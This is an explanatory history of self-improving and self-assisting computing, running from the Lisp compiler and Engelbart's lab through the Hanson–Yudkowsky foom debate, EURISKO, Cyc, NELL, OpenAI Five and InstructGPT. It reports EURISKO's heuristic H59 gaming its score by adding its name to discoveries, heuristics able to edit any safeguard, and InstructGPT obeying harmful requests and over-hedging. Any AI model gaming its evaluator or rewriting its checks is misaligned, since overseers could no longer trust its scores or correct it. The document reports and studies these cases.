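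MIT's programmers disagreed about whether to write a Lisp compiler in Lisp or in assembly language, a notation for individual machine instructions. The unsigned memo *The Compiler in LISP* (1959) explains that its writer chose Lisp because large changes were easier to make. According to Blair's *Structure of Lisp Compiler*, Robert Brayton's compiler in assembly language won out over Klim Maling's in Lisp because people argued it would obviously be faster. Brayton then left MIT, and the others had difficulty maintaining his program.

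Timothy Hart and Michael Levin wrote the next one in Lisp, and Olsen, in *The First Lisp Compiler*, describes it as the earliest that survives. It worked in two passes, first tidying the program and then producing instructions. It came to compile itself like this:

1. Hart and Levin wrote the compiler as a Lisp function. Its input was the definition of any Lisp function, and its output was a list of machine instructions that did the same job.
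2. The interpreter could run this function slowly, as it could run any other.
3. Lisp stores programs as lists, the same form in which it stores data, so the compiler's own definition was a valid input. Hart and Levin had the interpreter run the compiler on that definition.
4. The output was the compiler in machine instructions. They loaded it, and from then on it could compile other programs, or itself, without the interpreter.

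In 1962 Hart and Levin reported that compiled programs ran about forty times as fast as interpreted ones. If the interpreted compiler needed 40 minutes to compile itself, the compiled copy would need about one minute. Compiling it again would take another minute and produce the same compiler, so the loop would have reached a fixed point.

Suppose Levin thinks of a way to make compiled code run 25 percent faster and writes it into the compiler. He compiles the new version with the old one, and then compiles the new version with itself. Compiling now takes 48 seconds, and it won't get any faster until somebody has another idea. The faster compiler shortens the wait when testing that idea, but it doesn't help anyone think of it.

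### Shorter waits and half-formed ideas

In the 1950s, programmers usually punched their programs onto cards, handed them to an operator and collected the results hours later or the next day. A missing comma could delay their work by a day. In 1959, McCarthy proposed that MIT let many people share one computer, which would switch between them so quickly that each person seemed to have it to themselves. A group under Fernando Corbató demonstrated such a time-sharing system in 1961. Engelbart wanted even more for his own researchers, a computer that would interrupt its other work whenever the person at the screen needed it.

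Suppose a program has thirty errors, each of which shows up only after the previous one is fixed, and each takes ten minutes of thought to fix. With two runs a day, the programmer needs fifteen days. If each run returns its results immediately, the job takes five hours. This gain comes only once, because nearly all of the five hours is thinking, and a computer ten times faster would save almost nothing more.

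Short waits also changed what people tried. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who had founded MIT's AI group with McCarthy, published the essay *Why Programming Is a Good Medium for Expressing Poorly Understood and Sloppily Formulated Ideas*. He argued that, contrary to what most people thought, a programmer didn't have to understand an idea exactly before putting it into a computer. A program could hold rough rules of thumb, along with rules for when to try them and what to do if they conflicted, and its author would learn what the idea amounted to by running it. He too compared the computer to a violin, writing that beginners find it rigid and unpleasant and wrongly blame the instrument.

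Minsky's case depends on cheap trials. Nobody would submit a half-understood idea thirty times at two runs a day.

The AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford worked this way extensively. MIT's programmers wrote their own time-sharing system and, in the 1970s, Emacs, an editor that users could reprogram while using it. At Stanford, where McCarthy had moved, laboratory members wrote a circuit-drawing program and used it to design a faster successor to the computer it ran on.

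Warren Teitelman and his colleagues, first at the Boston firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman and then at PARC, built Interlisp, a version of Lisp surrounded by tools for changing programs as they ran. It kept a history of the programmer's commands, could undo their effects, and tried to correct misspelled names. Its makers used Interlisp to extend it, and Douglas Lenat later wrote his self-modifying programs there. The spelling corrector also shows what can go wrong when builders judge a tool by their own use. Teitelman had tuned it to his own typing mistakes, and other people complained that it corrected theirs badly.

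### What anyone measured

Nobody at the first computing laboratories seems to have kept the records needed to show that using their own tools sped them up. They would have had to time comparable jobs year after year, with about the same number of equally skilled people and the same computers. If a feature took ten weeks in 1965, seven in 1967 and three in 1969 under those conditions, that would be good evidence. Engelbart's team grew and got better machines during its best years, so even a rising count of inventions would not show that its own tools made it faster.

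Researchers at the time measured smaller things, such as how quickly people could select text. Engelbart's group timed people using a mouse, a light pen, a joystick and other devices, and published the results in 1967. Experienced users did best with the mouse. How much this helps the next round of research depends on how often a researcher selects text. A programmer who makes 1,000 selections a day and saves a second on each gains about 17 minutes, or 3.5 percent of an eight-hour day.

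Harold Sackman and two colleagues at the System Development Corporation, a California software company, measured something closer to the development loop. In a study published in 1968, they had twelve experienced programmers debug two programs each, one with time-sharing and one without. Time-sharing cut the average hours of work by about a third on one program and about two-thirds on the other, but used more computer time. The programmers differed far more, with the slowest taking up to 28 times as long as the fastest. With so few people and such large differences, the exact savings are uncertain. Even if they are right, they show only that time-sharing made debugging faster, not that debugging kept getting faster.

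The Doug Engelbart Institute, which promotes his ideas, later made stronger claims. It credits the bootstrapping strategy with "unprecedented results" and perhaps more breakthroughs than any similar laboratory has produced before or since, but it offers no measurement. The mouse, the linked documents and the shared screens were remarkable work by about 30 people, but the strategy is only one possible cause. Engelbart also had gifted programmers, generous military funding and an early start in a field with few competitors.

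### Hanson and Yudkowsky on Engelbart

In November 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about Engelbart in a series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools. It keeps the best versions to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

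In his next post, *Engelbart as UberTool?*, Hanson said Engelbart had come closer to trying it than anyone else he knew of, though Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world. Engelbart had seen early that computer tools were unusually good at improving one another, knew in detail what they would look like, and led a skilled team for years. Hanson thought that if any group could have pulled ahead of everyone else this way, it should have been Engelbart's.

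Hanson answered two days later in a post called *Friendly Teams*. He wrote that Engelbart's team "didn't come remotely close to displacing much of anything", and that its tools didn't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. He doubted that a few more key insights would have helped. Most tools, he argued, also need thousands of small ones, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to succeed where Engelbart's had failed.

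Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop had not been recursive enough. He argued that Engelbart had imagined users as able as himself, and no software could make them so. Engelbart had also overestimated how much of thinking consists of handling symbols on a page, since good ideas still come from parts of the brain that editing software doesn't affect. If a writer expects better editing to make her 20 percent more productive, but has overestimated tenfold how much of her effort goes into struggling with the typewriter, she gains only 2 percent.

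Yudkowsky used k for the number of further improvements that each improvement sets off, much as Turing had written about neutrons in an atomic pile. If k is below 1, the chain dies out. In one of his examples, a 50 percent gain leads to further gains of 10 percent and then 1 percent, for a combined factor of 1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01 ≈ 1.67. A laboratory of 30 people would do the work of 50, and then stop gaining on a world with thousands of engineers. It would also depend on that world for most of its progress. If a group produces only 1 percent of the advances it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own work speeds up its overall progress by 0.5 percent.

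Hanson objected to an earlier, equally low figure, asking whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern computer tools made an office worker only 10 percent more productive than the tools of 1950 did. Yudkowsky answered that he meant the part of the gain that people can reinvest in making still better tools, and that office work was no guide to it.

The laboratory's history supports Hanson on the outcome and gives some support to his explanation, since simple mail programs written elsewhere beat the elaborate one in NLS, and it took PARC, Apple and others to make the mouse popular. But Engelbart never ran the experiment that UberTool describes, because he showed his system to the world and offered it to the whole network. His laboratory then broke up over goals, leadership and service duties, so we don't know how much a more harmonious group could have achieved with its tools. The claim that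 the tools didn't make the team radically productive is an impression, because nobody measured that either.

Yudkowsky's account fits some of the same facts. The laboratory bought its computers from outside, so its own improvements could not speed up hardware production. Its worst problems in 1972 were disagreements about what to do and who should decide, which better editing did not resolve. But his percentages are invented, and he admitted to reading heavily between the lines of a single paper. Engelbart had also planned to improve methods and training as well as software, so the typewriter example covers only part of his plan. "Insufficiently recursive" can describe any loop that stalls, so it explains the stall only if somebody measures k separately, which nobody has done for Engelbart's laboratory.

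The two men agreed that Engelbart could not have advanced faster than the rest of the world, but disagreed about whether an AI could. Engelbart's case can't settle that disagreement because people did all the designing in his laboratory.

One reader of the blog Overcoming Bias thought both had looked for the loop on too small a scale. He argued that society as a whole had built the UberTool, since nobody could lay out the two billion transistors of the next processor without using the current one. This feedback loop is real, and there is much better evidence for it than for any loop inside Engelbart's laboratory. But the industry also hired more engineers and spent more money with each generation of chips, so its growth does not show that better tools alone would have kept it accelerating.

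## What happened when early programs were set to gather knowledge and improve themselves?

In Engelbart's laboratory, people came up with all the ideas. Between the 1950s and 2010, other researchers tried to build programs that would find some of their own improvements, or collect the knowledge they needed, with less and less human help. Several researchers also wrote down what went wrong, which Engelbart's group rarely did.

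### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, worked in his spare time on a program that learned to play checkers. The program looked a few moves ahead, scored each position it could reach, and assumed that the opponent would always choose the most damaging reply (*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, 1959). The score was a sum of measurements, each multiplied by a weight. One measurement was the difference in pieces. Samuel supplied 38 others, and the program used 16 of them at a time. It had to learn which ones to use and how much weight to give each.

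Samuel's checkers program learned by playing both sides, which he called Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights, so Alpha's next opponent was stronger. After Alpha had lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, a crude way to get it learning again when it had stopped improving.

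The adjustments followed much the same principle as the dopamine equation. Suppose Alpha scores a position at 8, and one move later its look-ahead gives a score of 12. The later score reflects more of the game, so the program treats it as the better estimate and the difference of 4 as an error in the earlier one. It then gives more weight to the measurements that had raised the first score and less to those that had lowered it.

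As in the dopamine model, guesses that agreed could still be wrong. Samuel noted that his program might have kept only measurements that never change, such as the number of squares on the board, so that every score matched the next. He prevented this by fixing the value of a piece advantage himself. That value also needed the right sign. With the sign reversed, he wrote, the program would learn to play a better and better game of "give-away" checkers, in which the goal is to lose one's pieces.

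The first 28 games were erratic. Alpha won 16 and lost 12, its most important measurement kept changing, and some fairly good amateurs found the program "tricky but beatable". In early experiments, Samuel had compared scores based on old weights with scores based on new ones, and the weights swung back and forth, as happens in a feedback loop that corrects too late. He also found that an opponent's bad play often misled the program. So he made it learn less from results that were better than it had predicted and try new measurements less often.

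In the next 28 games Alpha won 18, drew 6 and lost 4. A programming error had stopped Beta from copying Alpha for part of the series, so Alpha was sometimes beating an out-of-date opponent, and the record is not clear evidence that Alpha had improved.

Samuel's best-known claim is that a program could learn in 8 to 10 hours of play to beat the person who wrote it at checkers. This mattered because some people then doubted that a machine could learn at all. But beating its author was a modest standard. Samuel described the program as a better-than-average player, and after 28 games it still couldn't win an ending with two kings against one in a double corner.

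The program also could not invent new measurements, and Samuel wrote that nobody had found a satisfactory method for this. He had tried and failed to define some of the ideas that checkers experts use, so they were missing from his list, and self-play could not add them. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* reported a much stronger program in 1967, but it still could not outplay masters. Later programs have taught themselves board games to a far higher standard without such a list.

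### The knowledge bottleneck

Unlike a checkers program, which can test a move by continuing the game, a medical program can't test a rule by experimenting on people. In the 1970s the usual solution was an expert system, a program that applies rules gathered from human specialists.

A Stanford group began one of the first such programs, DENDRAL, in 1965. It worked out the structure of molecules from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules up and weighs the pieces. In the earliest version, the atomic weight of carbon was part of a function called WEIGHT, which programmers had to change whenever they met a new element. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter on the Stanford systems, it was already obvious that putting specialist knowledge into a program was a bottleneck.

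Edward Feigenbaum, one of DENDRAL's leaders, made this problem central to the field. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977), he described the work of a "knowledge engineer", who has to acquire an expert's knowledge and find a way to represent it. Experts can often solve a case more easily than they can explain how they did it, so interviewing them was slow. By 1986 there was a workshop on the problem. Gaines, one of the workshop's two founders, recalls planning for about 40 specialists and receiving some 120 papers.

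Meta-DENDRAL was an attempt to get the rules from data instead. The Stanford group gave it molecules of known structure, together with their spectra. For each molecule, the program listed the breaks that could have produced the observed pieces. It then looked for rules of the form "molecules with this arrangement of atoms break at this bond". It began with very general rules and added detail as long as this improved the fit to the data. A final pass merged overlapping rules and dropped those that made too many wrong predictions.

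Meta-DENDRAL found previously unpublished rules for one family of steroids, and the group reported them in a chemistry journal in 1976. According to the online database LittleSis, this was the first time a major scientific journal published knowledge inferred by an AI program. Measured spectra are about as good an outside check as a learner can have, but chemists still chose the molecules, supplied the vocabulary of atoms and bonds, and reviewed the rules. The new rules could improve DENDRAL's chemistry but not Meta-DENDRAL's ability to find rules.

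### How heuristics rewrote heuristics

Douglas Lenat wanted a program to improve itself. His first attempt, AM, which he wrote as a doctoral student at Stanford, appeared in 1976. It started with elementary set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some were for generating new concepts, and others were for assessing whether the results were interesting. A person watched it run, but Lenat wrote in 1977 that this user seldom intervened. AM rediscovered arithmetic and some number theory, and then stopped producing useful ideas.

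AM could add concepts, but its heuristics stayed as Lenat had written them, and they suited sets better than the subjects it later discovered. Lenat designed his next program to write new heuristics. He explains in *EURISKO* (1983) that it stored each heuristic as it did any other concept, as a record with named "slots" for such things as its conditions, its actions and a score for its past usefulness. A heuristic that could edit concepts could therefore also edit heuristics, much as the Lisp compiler could compile itself.

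One of EURISKO's heuristics was to generalize anything that had often worked. EURISKO applied it to a rule called H12, using another heuristic that changed an "and" in H12's conditions to an "or". The altered rule's conditions were met much more often, but the rule was useful no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. After trying them out, it kept one that prohibited replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, along with a variant of another.

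This is a small but real case of a program improving how it improves, which Engelbart would have called C work. But it was slow. A heuristic can be judged only by the concepts it leads to, so testing one took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable new heuristics, or about one every 45 hours. Lenat doesn't report when EURISKO found each heuristic, so we can't tell whether it found them faster as it improved. None of the 11 was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

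A wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes EURISKO as one of the first recursively self-improving systems. The H12 episode supports that description under the loose definition of recursive self-improvement, which includes gains that fizzle out. Lenat had also hoped that the program would usefully rewrite its own control code, the part that decides what to work on next, but he reported that its attempts always produced bugs.

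### The fleet tournaments

EURISKO's most famous success was in a war game called Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, following more than a hundred pages of rules, and the fleets then fight. Designing a ship involves about 50 choices with roughly ten options each, so there are about 10^50 possible designs.

Lenat had never played the game or seen anyone play it. He entered 146 concepts by hand and gave EURISKO a respectable starting fleet of twenty large ships. The program changed the design, simulated battles between fleets, and turned the differences between winners and losers into rules for the next design. Each battle took 2 to 30 minutes. After about 1,300 hours in total, it had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with large numbers of small weapons.

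Most opponents in the July 1981 national tournament brought about twenty ships with huge guns. In a typical first exchange, EURISKO's fleet lost 15 ships and sank only five, but it still had 81 ships left against 15. The count was 70 to 11 after the second exchange and 46 to 1 after the fourth. The fleet won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 a very different EURISKO fleet won again.

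Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. EURISKO won because the tournament used the same rules as the simulation, but Lenat acknowledged that little of this would apply to real naval design.

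Every morning Lenat went through EURISKO's work from the night before, deleting heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding the ones he understood and liked. He credited himself with about 60 percent of the win and EURISKO with 40 percent, and added that neither could have won alone. The split is only his impression, and he doesn't report a run without his morning edits, which would have tested it.

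Later retellings added details to the story. According to LessWrong, an online forum, the organisers changed the rules a week before the 1982 contest, then afterwards threatened to cancel the competition if Lenat entered again, so he agreed to stay away. But in a paper he revised in October 1982, Lenat was still looking forward to the 1983 contest. If he made such an agreement, he probably made it later than the story suggests.

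EURISKO also found a loophole in Lenat's scoring system. One of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, quickly reached a score of nearly 999, the maximum, and at first Lenat couldn't see why. Whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat had trouble preventing this because the heuristics had access to all the code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually put a small part of the program where the rest couldn't modify it. Samuel had fixed the value of a piece advantage for a similar reason.

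### Why the two programs stalled

Lenat had expected AM's methods to be easy to apply to heuristics, but the first results were almost always useless. He concluded that AM had worked partly by luck. He explained that it was editing short pieces of Lisp, not really searching among mathematical ideas. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so a small change to a short definition often gives another sensible one. For example, changing one word turns "a set whose members are all sets" into "a list whose members are all sets". AM's own discoveries had longer definitions, up to half a page, and its edits to those usually produced nonsense.

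Some heuristics were already more than a page long. Over six years, Lenat's group divided them into smaller, more specialized slots, reducing the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and the same simple edits began to produce good heuristics. EURISKO did some of this itself, adding about one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found. But people had begun the redesign and worked out why it was needed. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, a fuller account published in 1984, Lenat and Brown traced AM's limit to its failure to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up.

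Ritchie and Hanna (1984) made the more basic objection that Lenat had not explained clearly enough how AM worked. They doubted that the simple, uniform search he described could account for AM's discoveries, and suspected that he had tailored some heuristics to produce them. If he wrote a heuristic knowing that it would lead from sets to numbers, part of the discovery of numbers was his. In a draft reply, Lenat admitted to some sloppiness and said he strongly agreed with their moral, but wished they had picked another program to dissect.

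Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a "methodological failure" despite its interesting behaviour, because nobody had done the follow-up studies that might have explained that behaviour. Ken Haase rebuilt EURISKO at MIT to find out more. In *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987), he argued that a program must be able to use each new concept to build the next. Positive feedback requires this ability, and AM got worse at it as its definitions grew.

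Lenat kept his code private until he died. Three months later, in November 2023, a programmer known as White_Flame found files for AM, EURISKO and Traveller in an archive of the Stanford AI laboratory. *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko* argues that Lenat's thesis had misled critics by describing AM in informal pseudocode, and that both programs depended heavily on code that modified itself. Anyone can now compare the descriptions with the programs. But the recovered files may not include the version that won the tournament, because Lenat ran the tournament searches on Xerox machines and his work there is probably lost.

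### Cyc's plan to learn by reading

EURISKO needed a person to type in concepts for every new subject. Lenat decided that programs like it would keep stalling until they had the everyday knowledge that people bring to any subject. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that machine learning and language understanding had failed to scale up for the same reason. Their project began in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Texas. The plan was for staff to enter common sense by hand for about a decade, until the system knew enough to learn by reading and eventually by running its own experiments.

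The plan for Cyc relied on positive feedback with a threshold. A reader who knows more understands more of the next page, and so learns more from it. In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules. According to Lenat (1995), the staff had by then written about a million, such as "You have to be awake to eat" and "You can usually see people's noses, but not their hearts". That was about four times the minimum. From the mid-1990s, language understanding and machine learning were supposed to help gather the rest.

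People continued to do most of the work. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cycorp's staff still interviewed experts and read documents for each new customer. The company's 2021 brochure, *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform*, advertised 35 years of "painstakingly" writing rules as a strength.

Yuxi Liu, in an essay quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), estimates that Cyc accumulated about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that averages about eight minutes and $7 per assertion, though the totals also cover the project's other work. Liu concludes that Cyc failed and that the company's secrecy made matters worse. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, is kinder, calling Cyc a "magnificent experiment",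 though he admits that he never managed to use it.

Cyc's record doesn't rule out a threshold, since 30 million assertions may have been too few. But nobody published a yearly measure of how much Cyc could learn from a page without help, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was getting closer to the threshold. Language models have since learned a good deal of everyday knowledge from text without a hand-written base, which is strong evidence against Lenat's view that the base had to come first.

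### NELL and its drift

In January 2010, Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University started running the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program that began reading before it knew much. According to Mitchell (2010), the group gave it about 500 categories and relations, 10 to 20 examples of each, and 500 million web pages. Each day NELL had to extract more facts and learn to read better than it had the day before.

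Mitchell used cities to show how such a program can go wrong even when its first examples are all correct. The program starts with Paris, Pittsburgh, Seattle and Cupertino, and finds that these names often appear in the phrases "mayor of X" and "live in X". It searches for other words in those phrases and finds San Francisco and Austin, but also "denial", which appears in "live in denial". It then treats "denial" as a city and learns phrases that appear around it, including "traits such as X", which lead it to add "anxiety" and "selfish".

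To limit this kind of drift, Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, used several learners that could check one another:

1. One learner looked for telltale phrases, a second read lists and tables on web pages, and a third judged words by features such as capital letters and endings. A fourth inferred new facts from those NELL already held.
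2. NELL accepted a proposed fact if one learner was very confident of it or if several agreed.
3. It rejected facts that broke certain constraints. It would not accept a word as both a city and an emotion, for example, if the researchers had marked those categories as incompatible.
4. It retrained the learners on the enlarged collection and began again.

After 67 days NELL had more than 242,000 beliefs, of which an estimated 74 percent were true. Its accuracy fell during the run. When the researchers checked samples, they found about 90 percent of the beliefs from the first third of the run correct, 71 percent from the second, and 57 percent from the last. NELL kept adding beliefs at a similar rate, and in the last third it added about three false ones for every four true ones.

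Drift may not explain all of the drop in precision. A program finds the easiest facts first, so its precision would probably fall as it moved on to harder ones, even if its earlier mistakes didn't lead to new ones. Either way, the growing number of beliefs was a poor measure of whether NELL was learning to read better.

In mid-2010 the researchers went back to correcting NELL by hand, spending about five minutes on each category or relation every two weeks. For 500 categories and relations, that came to about 42 hours every two weeks, or half of one person's working time. Mitchell's *Never-Ending Learning* later reported more than 80 million beliefs, each with a level of confidence, so that figure is not comparable with the 242,000 beliefs NELL had fully accepted in 2010.

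### Where each program stopped

| Program | What judged the results | What people supplied | Where improvement stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's program | Its own look-ahead, the piece count and the results of games | The list of measurements | Below master level |
| Meta-DENDRAL | Measured spectra | Molecules, vocabulary and review | At rules for the chosen molecules |
| AM | Heuristics for what is interesting | Every heuristic | When its definitions grew too long to edit |
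| EURISKO | Simulations, and Lenat most mornings | Concepts for each subject and many of the slots | When it ran out of prepared material |
| Cyc | Its staff | Most of the knowledge | Before it could learn mainly by reading |
| NELL | Agreement among its learners | Categories, examples and corrections | When unchecked errors built up |

The programs with an easy outside check made the clearest progress without help. Cyc could grow only as fast as its staff could write and check rules. NELL grew quickly, but its learners shared one collection of beliefs, so their results could agree and still be wrong. A sound evaluator was not enough for continued improvement. Samuel's program could be tested against the rules of checkers, but his list of measurements limited how far it could improve. AM and EURISKO stalled similarly when their way of storing ideas no longer suited the ideas they needed.

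These programs also ran on tiny computers and may have been too slow. AM had to fit into about a million bytes of memory. When EURISKO searched for new microchip components, about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. Lenat thought that a rate of one in a billion would have been hopeless in the 1980s. A computer a million times faster could search 500 million candidates in the time EURISKO took to search 500, so greater speed removes some of the old limits, as long as the machine can test each candidate itself. Speed would have helped less with the next step in the chip work, where Lenat's group relied on a Stanford professor to work out how to build the designs.

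## What did the first deep-learning laboratories gain by revising as they went?

By the late 2010s, computers were fast enough for a program to test millions of its own attempts. Laboratories used that speed for deep learning, which trains networks with many layers and millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the inner loop, a program tried something, got a score and adjusted the network's parameters. People still closed the outer loop by deciding what information to give the network and what to reward. OpenAI, a laboratory founded in San Francisco in 2015, left unusually good evidence about the outer loop, because one of its teams revised a system for ten months and then trained the final design again from scratch.

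### Ten months of surgery

The system, OpenAI Five, played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how it learned by playing against itself, with a fifth of the games against older versions. Its score combined a reward for winning with smaller rewards, such as for collecting gold, that team members had chosen using their knowledge of the game.

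OpenAI Five trained from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. During that time the team kept changing the network and adding parts of the game it had left out. The game's publisher also released new versions, and OpenAI Five had to play the current one to face human teams. A laboratory would normally restart training from scratch after such changes. Doing that every two weeks was impractical, so the team developed ways to alter the network without losing what it had learned, and called them "surgery".

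Suppose one unit in the network computes 0.8 × health + 0.5 × gold. If health is 10 and gold is 4, its output is 10. The team wants to add a third input, the number of seconds until new creatures appear on the map. If its weight starts at zero, the output is still 10, and the program plays exactly as before. Training can then change the weight if the information helps. The team added timers of this kind in October 2018.

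One of the harder changes came in August 2018, when the team more than tripled the network, from about 44 million parameters to 157 million, by doubling the size of the part that carries memory from one moment to the next. If the new weights there had started at zero, the new units would have stayed identical throughout training. The team instead used small random weights, as large as it could make them without noticeably harming play.

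When the program first took control of "buyback", which returns a dead hero to the game for a price, it used the action less well than the hand-written rule it replaced, and its whole strategy began adapting to games in which both sides misused buyback. So the team allowed each new action in a few training games at first and slowly extended it to all of them.

The team also learned how much delayed feedback can harm training. At first, the machines running the games sent in whole games, so the data could be several hours and thousands of training steps out of date when it arrived. Adjustments based on it were "often useless or destructive", so the team switched to sending about 30 seconds of play at a time. In small-scale tests, a lag of about eight versions of the model, or a few minutes in a project of many months, was enough to slow learning considerably.

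On 13 April 2019, eight days after moving to a new version of the game, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public. Those wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, but without those games the rate is still about 99 percent.

### The same design, trained from scratch

After the victory, the team tested whether surgery had been a good idea by training a second system, Rerun, with the final design throughout. The training ran from 18 May to 12 July 2019 and took 150 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 770 for OpenAI Five up to the championship match. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day.) Rerun won more than 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped training it.

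Nobody had the final design in June 2018, so the months the team spent reaching it weren't wasted. Parts of that design could be developed only with a strong player, because an item that matters only in expert play can't be tested on a beginner. Surgery let the team run such tests on its best player at any time. If the team had instead trained a new system for two months after each of twenty major changes, the project would have taken 40 months. Berner and colleagues call this a naive comparison, since they would probably have made fewer changes. Those twenty runs would have used 3,000 petaflop/s-days, while OpenAI Five and Rerun together used about 920.

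Revising during training also left OpenAI Five a weaker player. Its skill levelled off below Rerun's, and Berner and colleagues don't isolate the cause. One possible cause is old parts that surgery couldn't easily remove. A team member found 128 parameters left over from an abandoned experiment, and after setting them all to zero, the program won about 55 percent of its games against the unaltered version. Another possible cause is hurried tuning. Before a tournament in August 2018, the team repeatedly changed the size of the training steps, hoping for a sudden improvement, and OpenAI Five lost both its games there.

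Rerun also had a simpler schedule of training settings, based on what the team had learned. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much harm came from surgery and how much from months of experimental settings, and there was only one run of each kind. Starting again also caused an unexpected problem. The team had added an item called Divine Rapier late in the original run without trouble, but when a fresh run included it from the beginning, the program got worse as it started using the item and improved again only when the team banned it.

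Engelbart's staff had complained that their laboratory never redesigned its makeshift systems. The OpenAI team did redesign its own, and its experience suggests that it is sensible for a laboratory to revise a system to find out what to build, and then build it cleanly.

The team's list of successful major changes does not suggest that the outer loop was speeding up. Of the 15 dated entries after the start, 13 fall between mid-August and 20 December 2018, and only two fall in the next four months. The design may have been nearly finished by then. But a better Dota player could only help people test their ideas for the next change, not propose changes to the network design.

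### Learning what people prefer

A game of Dota ends with a winner, but no rule can settle whether a piece of writing was helpful, so OpenAI used people as the evaluator. Its language model GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word on web pages, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. Asked what a list in a short program was for, it once replied with four multiple-choice options and no answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explain how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT:

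1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Customers tried early versions on a web page, and OpenAI collected their prompts. For about 33,000 prompts, most of them from customers, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst.
3. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict these rankings.
4. The first model answered another 31,000 customer prompts. The reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the first model made it harder to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

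Customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so contractors wrote about nine-tenths of the prompts in the first step to start the loop. Once customers had a model that could follow instructions, even a mediocre one, they wrote more of them. They supplied four-fifths of the prompts for the rankings, which helped to produce a better model.

The reward model gives every answer a score, r. For two answers A and B, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers A is:

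P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two answers have equal scores, the chance that a contractor prefers the first is 50 percent. If the first answer's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73 percent, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. One ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs to learn from, and the finished reward model can score new answers without anyone reading them.

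Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. That share fell to 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples to imitate, so part of the gain came from bringing out abilities GPT-3 already had. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3.

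That is a large improvement for very little computing, but the small model didn't necessarily have more knowledge than the big one. The contractors judged answers to the kinds of request OpenAI's customers made. This training made models worse on some standard tests of reading and translation, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training material.

### Forty people's judgment

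OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It chose people who ranked answers and flagged sensitive text much as its researchers did, and the researchers answered the contractors' questions in a shared chat room. Even so, two contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73 percent of the time. To save money, OpenAI had only one person judge most comparisons.

A separate group of contractors, who had not passed the screening or produced any training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This is reassuring, but they came from the same two suppliers. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the model on the preferences of a small, mostly English-speaking group, who followed instructions the researchers wrote. They also acknowledge that the prompts came from customers, most of whom came off a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees.

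OpenAI's instructions to its contractors affected how InstructGPT behaved. The company had told them to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is why the model hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. Contractors prioritized helpfulness when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final tests. InstructGPT usually obeyed harmful requests, as one might expect from that training.

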